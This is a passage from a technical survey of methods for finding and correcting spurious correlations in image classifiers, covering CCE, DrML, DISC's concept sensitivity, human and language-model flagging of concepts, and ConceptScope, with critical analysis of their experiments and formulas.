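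In another test, with the planted concept removed from the bank, CCE usually listed related concepts. For dogs with beds, the top five were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". For bears with chairs, they were "food", "candlestick", "plate", "lamp" and "fabric", from which a user might guess a dining room.

This works only if the bank contains something close to the missing concept, as "mountain" is to snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. TCAV revealed the network's reliance on the tag if the tag was one of the tested concepts. If they tested only clinical concepts, none of which resembles a hospital tag, the scores didn't differ significantly from those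 of a normal network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants conclusively rejected a classifier that relied on a spurious signal only if they had TCAV's results and knew in advance which signals to look for.

### Tests on medical images

Abid and colleagues tried CCE on a network that classifies photographs of 114 skin conditions with 20% overall accuracy. The training data for one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, had 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of the darkest. CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the three most negative concepts for 23 of 24 misclassified images of the condition on dark skin, meaning that the network would have been more likely to recognise the condition on lighter skin.

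The result fits the imbalance in the data, but two things weaken it. The paper gives 24 both as the number of dark-skin training images for this condition and as the number of test errors. The researchers say they randomly assigned 80% of the images to training, which would leave only about six such images for testing, so some of the 24 errors may be on training images. They also don't report how often "dark skin type" ranks this high for conditions with more balanced data. A dermatologist did find CCE's explanations plausible, including those in which the cause of the error was blur, hair or a picture taken from too far away.

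The chest X-ray test used a network trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on frontal images from one institution. The researchers tested it on images from another institution, which also took X-rays from the side. For all 150 misclassified side views in their sample, "lateral view" had the most negative score.

This result is less impressive than it looks because Abid and colleagues name only six concepts for the test: lateral view, frontal view, two heart and lung conditions, gender and age under 24. Only concepts that seem present can receive a negative score, so there were at most a few alternatives to "lateral view". The test shows that CCE can confirm a suspicion when the right concept is on a short list, which is easier than finding the cause among 168 concepts.

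### Scoring concepts described in words

CCE's scores also depend on the images chosen for each concept. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) fitted the CAVs twice, each time with a different random sample of 30 images from CCE's concept sets. The two "stripe" vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, and the two rankings of concepts had a very low correlation. Abid and colleagues used 100 images, so their scores were probably more stable.

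In another example, CCE gave "grass" a large negative score when explaining what separates a green apple from a strawberry, although the picture contained no grass. CCE's limits should prevent it from removing a concept that is absent, so the "grass" classifier had presumably responded to the apple's green color.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, CounTEX, keeps the search but takes its concept directions from text. For each concept, it subtracts CLIP's representation of "a photo of object" from its representation of the same phrase with the concept added. Two small networks translate between CLIP's features and those of the classifier under study. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) uses a similar search for medical images.

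Kim and colleagues compared CounTEX with CCE on animal and bird datasets that list the attributes of each class. An explanation did well if it gave high scores to attributes that only the target class has and low scores to those that only the predicted class has. CounTEX reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for CCE.

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) present DrML, a method that needs no test images to diagnose classifiers built on CLIP's image features. CLIP's representations of an image and its caption differ by a nearly constant vector, which is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ. A linear classifier that ignores this vector gives the same output for an image and its caption, so researchers can test it with sentences instead of images.

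For Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues combined 200 species names with four places to make sentences such as "a photo of a [species] in the ocean". They then measured the influence of each attribute $a$ on class $c$ by its Shapley value:

$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \subseteq A\setminus\{a\}} \frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\big(p_c(F\cup\{a\}) - p_c(F)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of all attributes, and $p_c(F)$ is the average probability of class $c$ for sentences with the attributes in $F$. The formula gives the average change in this probability from adding $a$ to different combinations of the other attributes. "Ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 and "lake" by 0.07, while "broadleaf forest" lowered it by 0.15 and "bamboo forest" by 0.19.

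Unlike CCE, DrML includes a repair step that continues training the classifier on sentences describing the groups it gets wrong. The table compares the result with Group DRO and with JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the images the first model misclassified.

| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Actual accuracy | After training on text | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
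| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The text predicted the accuracy of each group well. Training on sentences then raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23 percentage points, a large gain for a method that needs no new images. Zhang and colleagues' claim that DrML outperforms JTT is true for three of the groups but not for the worst one.

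Text can also give false alarms. In a test with coloured shapes, the accuracy predicted from text was 50% on pink triangles, a combination missing from the training data, but the classifier got 98.6% of the actual images right. Zhang and colleagues also note that textures and orientations are hard to put into words. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) extends the approach to classifiers not built on CLIP and uses a language model to propose the attributes.

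### Core concepts can also correct errors

A concept scores highly in CCE if adding it would help correct an error, whether or not the concept is spurious. Suppose a network misclassifies one zebra because its stripes are faint and another because it is standing on concrete instead of grass. Adding "stripes" corrects the first error and adding "grass" corrects the second. Both concepts score highly because their vectors point towards the network's weights for "zebra". The objective doesn't account for whether the link between concept and class would hold in other data.

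*Concept-SAE* (2025), which uses a different method that also edits concept scores, gives a real example from CelebA. When a network had classified men as women, raising the scores for "beard", "moustache" and "Adam's apple" corrected the predictions. These features are relevant to the task, even though not every man has a beard. It might be sensible to help the network detect beards better, whereas retraining it to ignore beards could make it less accurate.

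Core concepts also rank highly in CCE's own results. In the test with the planted concept missing from the bank, the top five concepts included the class ("dog", "cat" or "bird") or a dog's "muzzle" in 13 of the 20 scenarios. Even with "snow" in the bank, "dog" and "muzzle" sometimes ranked first and second when the model was trained on images of dogs with snow. Abid and colleagues give this as one reason for counting the top three concepts instead of only the first.

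The 95% figure counts an image as a success if the planted concept is anywhere in the top three. At least two of the three concepts listed for each image are therefore not the planted one. Someone who treated all three as spurious might train a dog classifier to ignore muzzles.

The two main tests of CCE are the planted-correlation test, where the right answer is a concept unrelated to the class, and Kim and colleagues' test, where the right answers are the attributes that define the class. A method can do well on both only if it finds whatever the network relies on, without distinguishing between these two kinds of concept.

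In the planted-correlation test, the researchers knew that snow is not part of a dog, but they couldn't have learned this from the training data. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in a dataset appears with a bed, nothing in the data can show which of the two is the core concept. Similarly, DrML measures the influence of "ocean", but the judgement that a bird's location shouldn't matter comes from Zhang and colleagues.

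Wu and colleagues also compared CCE with DISC on Waterbirds and found that the two gave similar explanations. This comparison can't show whether either method separates spurious concepts from core ones, because DISC's candidate concepts for that dataset include almost no bird features.

CCE diagnoses errors but doesn't choose which concepts to act on or retrain the network. A user who repeatedly sees "dark skin type" can collect more photographs of dark skin. Abid and colleagues left CCE's effect on debiasing to future work. DISC automates the choice of concepts and the retraining, using a different score called concept sensitivity.

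## Scoring concepts by how unstable they are across the training data

DISC flags a concept if the strength of its link with a class varies a lot across parts of the training data. Suppose some cat photographs were taken in bedrooms and others in gardens. Networks trained on either group would learn to use whiskers, but only the one trained on bedroom photographs would learn to use beds. Wu and colleagues measure this instability with a score called **concept sensitivity**, which needs no labels for the spurious attribute. DISC divides the training data into parts, measures how strongly each concept is tied to each class in each part, and takes the variance across parts.

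### Dividing the data into environments

DISC starts from a network already trained by ERM on the same task. It runs the training images through this network and records the features and predictions for each one. Within each class, it then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $k$ bell-shaped clouds and assigns each image to one of them. Cats on beds might form one cluster and cats on sofas another. An **environment** joins one cluster from each class:

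$$G_j = \bigcup_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} G_j^{(y)}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $G_j^{(y)}$ is the $j$-th cluster of class $y$. Every environment therefore contains images from all the classes. The clusters stay the same throughout training, but their numbering is arbitrary, so DISC shuffles it before each pass over the data. For example, cats on beds may share an environment with dogs beside bikes in one pass and with dogs on benches in the next.

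The method relies on the ERM network having learned features that separate images by their spurious attributes. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that a skin-lesion classifier's features separated benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch from those without one, although the labels didn't include patches. They also give a general reason to expect this. If a network misclassifies one kind of cat picture more often than another, the two kinds must differ in its features, because its prediction depends only on those features.

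Errors first enter DISC at this clustering step. Including the predictions in the clustering helps separate the cats that the ERM network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. But a network that has fitted its training set perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network had, gives nearly the same prediction for every image in a class. Its predictions would therefore add little to the clustering, though its features could still separate the backgrounds.

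A network that uses both the bird and the background is also a less reliable reference model than one that uses only the background. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced a related method, EIIL, proves that a reference model that uses only the spurious feature gives the greatest possible contrast between environments. An ordinary ERM model may still give useful environments, as it did on Waterbirds, but without this guarantee.

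Rare groups are another difficulty. Sohoni and colleagues found that Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and classifiers often do badly on small clusters. A Gaussian mixture could easily miss the 56 waterbirds on land. Wu and colleagues found that their clusters matched the true groups well on MetaShift but captured only part of the spurious attributes on Waterbirds.

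### From gradients to concept sensitivity

Let $\omega$ be the weights of the last linear layer in the network that DISC is training. For each environment, DISC computes the **environment gradient matrix**

$$M_j = \nabla_\omega\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G_j}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the whole network and $\ell$ is the loss. The matrix has one row per class and one column per feature. Each entry gives the rate at which the average loss in the environment changes with one weight. To save time, DISC estimates the matrix from a small batch of images.

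DISC then takes the product of each concept's CAV, $v_i$, with the matrix. The result, $v_i \cdot M_j^\top$, has one number for each class and measures how strongly training on that environment would tie the concept to the class. The concept's **dominant class** is the one with the largest total over all environments:

$$y_i' = \arg\max_{y} \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_i \cdot M_j^\top\Big)_y$$

The number for the dominant class is the **concept tendency score**, and concept sensitivity is its variance across environments:

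$$S_i = \operatorname{Var}\Big(\big\{(v_i \cdot M_j^\top)_{y_i'} \,:\, j = 1,\dots,k\big\}\Big)$$

Here is an invented example with three environments, in which all three concepts have "cat" as their dominant class.

| Concept | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| Wrinkle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.047 |
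| Whiskers | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

"Whiskers" has the highest average, so a score based on the strength of the link would rank it first. Its sensitivity is the lowest because the link hardly varies. Giving a stable concept a low score is the main difference from CCE, in which core and spurious concepts can both score highly. DISC uses the sensitivities to set how often it blends in images of each concept.

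The variance is not adjusted for the size of the scores, so a strong link can have a higher sensitivity than a weak one even if it varies less in proportion. A core concept with tendency scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.7 would have a sensitivity of 0.06, above that of "wrinkle", whose largest score is six times its smallest. Doubling the length of the CAV also quadruples the sensitivity, so the scores are comparable only if all the vectors have the same length. Wu and colleagues specify only the direction of the vector.

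### The sign of the gradient

For the usual cross-entropy loss, the product of the CAV and the matrix has a simple form:

$$(v_i \cdot M_j^\top)_y = \mathbb{E}_{G_j}\Big[\big(p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}_y\big)\,\big(v_i\cdot g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x)$ stands for the image's features, $p_y(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $y$, and $\mathbf{1}_y$ is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Each image contributes its prediction error multiplied by how strongly the concept appears in its features.

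Taken literally, this formula gives the wrong dominant class at the start of training. An untrained network gives every image a 50% chance of being a cat, so the first factor is −0.5 for a cat on a bed. "Bed" therefore gets a negative score for "cat" and a positive one for "dog". Wu and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, because they describe the updated decision boundary as aligning with "bed" for "cat", and training moves the weights against the gradient.

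Their proof does use the opposite sign. It replaces the matrix with the features multiplied by the label minus the prediction, which for squared error points in the direction that lowers the loss. In slides about DISC, Wu and colleagues write the matrix as the gradient times a factor $\lambda$ without stating the sign of $\lambda$, and the README for their code doesn't mention the sign.

With two classes, the two scores add up to zero. Reversing the sign therefore leaves the sensitivity unchanged but swaps the dominant class. DISC would then blend beds into pictures of cats instead of dogs and strengthen the shortcut it is meant to remove. With more than two classes, the sensitivity can change too. The concepts DISC reports for each class suggest that the experiments used the intended sign, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper's formulas should check the sign in the source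 code. The examples below use the intended sign.

### How errors affect the score

The loss gradient is the second place where errors enter. An image the network classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing, so the score depends mostly on images the network still gets wrong or is unsure about.

For example, suppose there are two environments, each half cats and half dogs. Every cat has whiskers, but only the cats in the first environment are on beds. No dog has whiskers or is on a bed. Each concept has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. We can compare an untrained network with one that has learned to rely on beds and assigns "cat" a probability of 95% for cats on beds and 40% for other cats.

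| Network | Concept | Score with beds | Score without beds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Bed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Untrained | Whiskers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Relies on beds | Bed | 0.025 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Relies on beds | Whiskers | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.019 |

Scoring with the untrained network gives the right answer, but scoring with the biased network makes "whiskers" look spurious. Most of the biased network's remaining errors are cats without beds, and putting more weight on whiskers would correct them. Training would therefore strengthen "whiskers" much more in the second environment than in the first.

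The reversal depends partly on the scale. If a missing bed counted as −1, and the biased network gave dogs a 5% probability of "cat", "bed" would keep its lead with a sensitivity of 0.026. DISC also starts blending in concept images in the first pass, so its network may never become as biased as this one. Still, the calculation suggests the score is most reliable early in training. If the data also include dogs on beds that the biased network misclassifies as cats, the dominant class of "bed" can switch to "dog", because correcting those errors means associating beds with dogs.

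Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the sensitivity of core concepts goes to zero while that of spurious ones doesn't. The model assumes that core concepts have the same distribution in every environment, that spurious ones vary by at least a fixed amount, and that each core concept contributes vanishingly little. Without the last assumption, errors caused by spurious concepts would make the gradients of core concepts vary too, as they do for "whiskers" above.

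Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a network has stopped relying on a concept. A network with no training loss has no gradient, so all its sensitivities are zero whatever it relies on. On ISIC, Wu and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of the top three concepts fell almost to zero with DISC, whereas with ERM it rose during training and stayed high. The contrast with ERM makes the fall stronger evidence that DISC's network relies less on the artefacts, but the test scores are better evidence.

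### Noise and overlapping concepts

Small batches add noise that raises a concept's expected sensitivity, even if the concept is perfectly stable. If the contributions of individual images to the concept's score have variance $\sigma^2$, a batch of $B$ images adds about $\sigma^2(k-1)/(kB)$. Averaging over many passes doesn't remove this increase, because a variance is never negative. Wu and colleagues train with batches of 10 to 32 images. If the batches for the gradient matrix are equally small, an FMoW batch can contain at most 10 of the 62 classes.

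A CAV that partly represents another concept also distorts the score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such mixtures are common even among accurate CAVs. If the "whiskers" vector in the first example included half of the "bed" vector, its scores would become 0.95, 0.50 and 0.65, and its sensitivity would rise from 0.002 to 0.035. *ICON decomposition* adds that CAV-based scores can shift substantially with the dataset used for the audit. DISC treats such shifts as evidence that a concept is spurious, but the CAV may cause some of them.

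### A score based only on errors

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also combine concept vectors with loss gradients, but they need no environments. They look only at misclassified images and change the features $a$ instead of the weights:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(h(a), y)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network after the features, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $d$ is the step size. The minus sign means that the step lowers the loss, which improves the prediction. A concept gets a high score for "waterbird" if the step tends to add it to waterbirds that the network missed and remove it from landbirds that the network called waterbirds. The reasoning is that a missed waterbird already has the core features of its class, so it probably lacks the spurious one.

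The concepts come from a decomposition of the network's features and have no names. On Waterbirds, the average correlation with the background, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for the flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others. On CelebA, the average correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. Unlike DISC, the method doesn't depend on good clusters, but it needs enough errors to compare. It also assumes that every member of a class shows the core features, which may not hold for faces.

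### When do spurious concepts vary more than core ones?

Concept sensitivity rests on the premise that spurious concepts are unevenly spread within a class while core concepts are not. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) provides a real example that fits, from a chest X-ray classifier's results for pneumothorax. About 80% of the positive test images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition and not a sign of it. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. When the researchers clustered the features, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% in a cluster with many. Environments built from those clusters would make a "chest drain" concept look highly unstable.

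The premise fails if a spurious cue appears in every image of a class. If every cat in the calculation above were on a bed, "bed" would get the same scores as "whiskers", and its sensitivity for the untrained network would be zero. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the training data are representative. But a cue that never varies is the shortcut a network is most likely to learn, and DISC would treat it as a core concept.

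Data collection can produce such cues. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. They describe how the training data was collected as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. If all positive images came from one source and all negative images from another, any difference between the sources would be constant within each class. DISC's version of MetaShift has a mild form of this problem because every cat in the training data appears with a bed or a sofa. "Bed" and "sofa" vary between clusters, but "indoors" probably varies much less.

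The opposite failure occurs when a core feature appears in only some images. If the cats in one environment face the camera and those in the other face away, "whiskers" gets the scores that "bed" had before. Many classes are mixtures like this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a set of bone and joint X-rays whose "abnormal" class includes fractures (30% of abnormal cases), degenerative joint disease (43%) and metal hardware (11%). A fracture is a good reason to call an X-ray abnormal, although most abnormal X-rays don't show one.

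Such a feature is at risk only if the clusters separate the images that have it from those that don't, and in these X-rays they mostly didn't. Degenerative disease appeared in 12% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 8% of those in a cluster with few. Hardware appeared in 29% and 26%, respectively. A core concept spread this evenly would keep a low sensitivity.

Unequal class sizes can also make a core concept look unstable. Suppose all cats have whiskers, but cats make up 90% of one environment and 10% of the other. For an untrained network, "whiskers" scores 0.45 and 0.05, which gives a sensitivity of 0.04, more than twice that of "bed" in the balanced case. DISC ensures that every class appears in each environment, but its formulas don't make the proportions equal.

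Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, arrive at a similar requirement for a related family of methods, which infer groups and then train a classifier to behave the same way in all of them. They prove that such methods need two things:

- Every spurious link has to vary between groups, because the best classifier under the training objective will keep using any link that doesn't.
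- The classes have to appear in the same proportions in every group.

Clustering doesn't guarantee that the groups will have matching class proportions or expose every spurious cue. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to a set of sentence pairs, one class was 2.87 times as common as the other in the first group and 0.17 times as common in the second. They also show that when there are two spurious cues, EIIL's groups can expose only the stronger one. DISC could likewise miss weaker cues on ISIC, which has seven artefacts, because it clusters only once. The class proportions are easier to fix, and Chen and colleagues do so by weighting the images.

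No refinement of the clustering can remove the problem altogether. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that core and spurious features can't be told apart from images and labels alone. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85% of the time. There are two ways such data could have come about:

- The first feature is core. The second is spurious and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
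- The second feature is core. The first is spurious and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The two datasets are identical once their environments are merged. Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments on coloured digits. EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the core feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

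Lin and colleagues warn that spurious features don't always differ more between clusters than core features do. DISC assumes that they do, so its score works when that assumption holds for the data. The proof does allow for outside information, and DISC gets some from the user, who chooses which categories of concepts to consider.

### Checks against known spurious cues

To test the score on ISIC, where Bissoto and colleagues had already labelled the artefacts, Wu and colleagues added up each concept's sensitivity over all the passes. They then compared the top three concepts with artefacts that were strongly associated with the diagnosis. They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) and, for two yes-or-no variables, equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. The table pairs each artefact with the concept it most resembles. Wu and colleagues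 state only the pairing of rulers with "stripes", so the other two are inferences from appearance.

| Artefact | Cramér's V | Similar concept | Cumulative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.411 | Stripes | 0.032 |
| Ink markings | 0.215 | Stained | 0.030 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.184 | Dotted | 0.056 |

The two lists contain similar items in a different order. "Dotted" has the highest sensitivity, but the corresponding artifact, gel bubbles, has the weakest association of the three. "Stripes" ranks above "stained", as rulers rank above ink. However, the sensitivities differ only slightly, while the association for rulers is almost twice that for ink. Wu and colleagues call the alignment strong. That is fair at most for the concepts DISC found, not for their ranking.

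The two numbers measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same order. An artefact found in every melanoma and no benign lesion would have a Cramér's V of 1 but could have almost no sensitivity.

The pairings are also questionable. The bank has no concept for rulers, ink or gel, so the researchers matched concepts to artefacts by resemblance after seeing the results. The bank does include "bubbly", "lined" and "smeared", which seem at least as close to the artefacts but didn't reach the top three. Dots and streaks can also be real signs of melanoma, and Enouen and Galhotra count "irregular streaks" as a core concept. A more direct check would have been to fit a CAV for each of the seven artefacts using Bissoto and colleagues' labels, then compare all seven sensitivities with the associations.

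Wu and colleagues also tested DISC without the right concepts in the bank. On MetaShift, removing "bed" and "sofa" changed the top three concepts for "cat" from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". On Waterbirds, removing "bamboo" and "forest" changed the top three for "landbird" from "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and "plant". Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2% on MetaShift and 0.9% on Waterbirds. Like CCE, DISC can evidently work with related concepts when the exact ones are missing.

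The MetaShift result is better evidence for the score than the ISIC check. None of the candidate concepts "cat", "paw", "ear" and "muzzle" reached the top three, whereas CCE often ranked such concepts highly in its own tests. But Wu and colleagues list only the top three, so "cat" could have been fourth.

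## Judging which concepts are irrelevant to the task

CCE and DISC can't learn from the training images alone that a bed isn't part of a cat, but people know this from what the words mean. Some methods therefore have a person, or a model trained on other data, decide from each concept's meaning whether it should influence the classification.

### Flags from people

CBDebug first shows a person the concepts that a trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses. The person marks the spurious ones, and CBDebug retrains the model to rely less on them. Enouen and Galhotra tested this with six computer science graduate students, who each judged two kinds of CBM on both Waterbirds and MetaShift.

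For PIP-Net, the students saw the ten training patches that activated each concept most, and could open three full images showing where the concept was active. Their instructions were to mark concepts that didn't focus on the right object. For Post-hoc CBM, they saw only words, such as "lake" or "hooked seabird beak", and marked those that seemed irrelevant or non-causal. The instructions also described a wolf classifier that relied on snow, as an example of the kind of shortcut to look for.

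Two students judged each trained model, and their average agreement depended heavily on the kind of concept.

| Concepts shown as | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches (PIP-Net) | 97.9% | 82.4% |
| Words (Post-hoc CBM) | 51.4% | 44.8% |

This is probably because patches show what a concept responds to, while words need interpretation. One Post-hoc CBM's top five concepts for "cat" included "mouse", which could mean the animal or the computer accessory. "Tree-clinging-like body", a top concept for landbirds, describes a bird's shape, but CLIP's representation of the phrase may also respond to trees. On MetaShift, PIP-Net's patches separated the concepts less cleanly, which probably explains the lower agreement there.

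The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing patches instead of words, because the instructions also differed, as did the number of concepts (100 to 200 for PIP-Net, 10 to 30 for Post-hoc CBM). Enouen and Galhotra also don't define agreement. If it is the share of concepts on which both students made the same choice, two people who each marked half the words at random would agree on 50%, so the scores for words would be no better than chance. If it is the overlap between the two sets of marked concepts, the same random marking would give only about 33%.

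Agreement doesn't show that the marks are correct, either. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tests this better by comparing people's choices with random ones. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers edited classifiers for nine tasks, each with a planted correlation. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. The participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know the planted correlation and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

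| Concepts removed | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random choice | 60.4% |
| People's choice | 71.9% |
| Best choice at each step, using test accuracy | 74.0% |

All 30 people improved accuracy on average, though only eight improved it in every task. They got over 80% of the gain that a procedure with access to the test results could get, and they needed 34 seconds per task.

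They removed 3.65 concepts per task on average. In a similar experiment, removing only the planted concept raised accuracy by just 2.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence that removing related concepts may also help, because the two experiments used different concept banks.

These removals affected one class at a time, whereas CBDebug's marks apply to the whole task. This rarely matters with two classes, but when there are many, a concept can be core for one class and spurious for another. In satellite images, water is good evidence of a dam but poor evidence of a stadium. Marking "water" as spurious would train the model to rely on it less for both. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge this limitation. DISC handles the problem better because it links each concept to a dominant class.

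People also see only the concepts the model uses at the time. In one Waterbirds model, the top concepts included "lake", "harbor" and "forest". After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, it began using "water" and "bamboo", which nobody had marked. CBDebug's retraining avoided this on Waterbirds, but its model for hair colour ended up with "granite", "mirror" and "house" among its top concepts for dark hair. A second round of marking could catch these.

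### Flags from language models

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old language model by then. The prompt named the task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, and asked for a verdict on each concept with a brief justification. It gave two conditions for calling a concept spurious:

- The concept is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object itself.
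- It may correlate with the label because of bias in the dataset, as scenery or a nearby object might, but has no causal link to what the object is.

The rule works well for birds and beaches but is less clear for hair colour, where the spurious attribute is gender and the original model relied on "male face" and "female face". A face is an anatomical attribute of a person, so the first condition would keep both concepts unless "the object" means the hair. Neither concept was among the top concepts after retraining, so GPT-3.5-turbo presumably marked both as irrelevant.

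On average, the language model marked more concepts as irrelevant than the students. Without a list of right answers, it is hard to say whether the model marked too many or the students too few. Marking too many is risky for a bottleneck with only 10 to 30 concepts, because few may be left to classify with.

GPT-3.5-turbo also judged the concepts only by their names. A CAV named "dotted" might respond to pigment in a mole, which can be a sign of melanoma, or to bubbles in the gel on the skin, which are an artefact. Neither a person nor a language model can tell from the name alone which one the network has learned.

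*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a later method, SITH, to CLIP's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an image. SITH splits each head's weights into separate directions and describes each direction with a short list of concepts instead of a single phrase. One list contains "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". A newer language model, GPT-5-mini, then judges which lists are relevant to the task, and SITH switches off the directions that represent backgrounds.

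On Waterbirds, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6% without retraining. Switching off the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 45.1%, so the choice of directions mattered. This is good evidence that a language model can pick out background concepts, at least when the descriptions are detailed and the shortcut is as obvious as an ocean background.

Judging whole concepts can be too coarse for medical images, where the same texture may be a symptom in one place and an artefact in another. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) instead has a vision-language model judge regions of each image. People write a description of each class, which takes far less work than labelling every image, and the vision-language model uses it to decide which regions show core features. The method turns these decisions into masks for correcting the classifier.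 On knee X-rays and skin lesions, it improved worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy.

### ConceptScope: learning the concepts and sorting them

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, need neither a list of names nor a person to judge them. They learn the concepts from data with a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites a vector of features as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For a feature vector $z$, it computes

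$$f(z) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\top z), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^\top f(z)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f(z)$ measures how strongly one concept is present, and $\hat z$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

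(The paper puts $z$ in the penalty instead of $f(z)$, evidently a slip, since $z$ is fixed and penalising it would have no effect.)

Choi and Lim trained the SAE on CLIP's features for patches of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. CLIP describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, and the SAE's dictionary has 32,768 entries. They discarded entries that never responded strongly or that responded to too many images, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named these from example images for about $7 in total. The names are only for human readers and are not used in the sorting.

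For each class, ConceptScope sorts concepts into three types. **Target** concepts are needed to recognise the class, as a shell is for a sea turtle. **Context** concepts accompany it, and **bias** concepts are context concepts that are unusually prominent. To find the targets, the method covers up parts of images and measures how well the rest matches the class name. Let $s(x,y)$ be CLIP's similarity between image $x$ and the name of class $y$. Let $x_c$ be the image with only the region of concept $c$ visible, and $x_{-c}$ the image with that region hidden. Averaging over images of the class gives a necessity score $N$ and a sufficiency score $S$, and their mean is the alignment score $A$:

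$$N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s(x,y)}{s(x_{-c},y)}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s(x_c,y)}{s(x,y)}\right], \qquad A = \frac{N+S}{2}$$

In a picture of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when the train was hidden and rose to 0.27 when only the train was visible, so $N$ is 1.25, $S$ is 1.08 and $A$ is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti barely changed the similarity, and showing only those regions lowered it.

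A concept counts as a target for a class if its alignment score is at least $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that class. Choi and Lim choose $\alpha$ to separate high scores from low ones as cleanly as possible, and the best value was 0 or 1 on each of six datasets. The threshold is relative, so the top-scoring concept always counts as a target when $\alpha = 0$, even if no concept in the dictionary belongs to the class.

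The test for bias is also relative, since a context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. This measures how common the concept is within the class, but doesn't check whether it is less common in other classes. If half of all landbirds and half of all waterbirds were in forests, "forest" could count as a bias for both, although it wouldn't help tell them apart.

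### How well ConceptScope works

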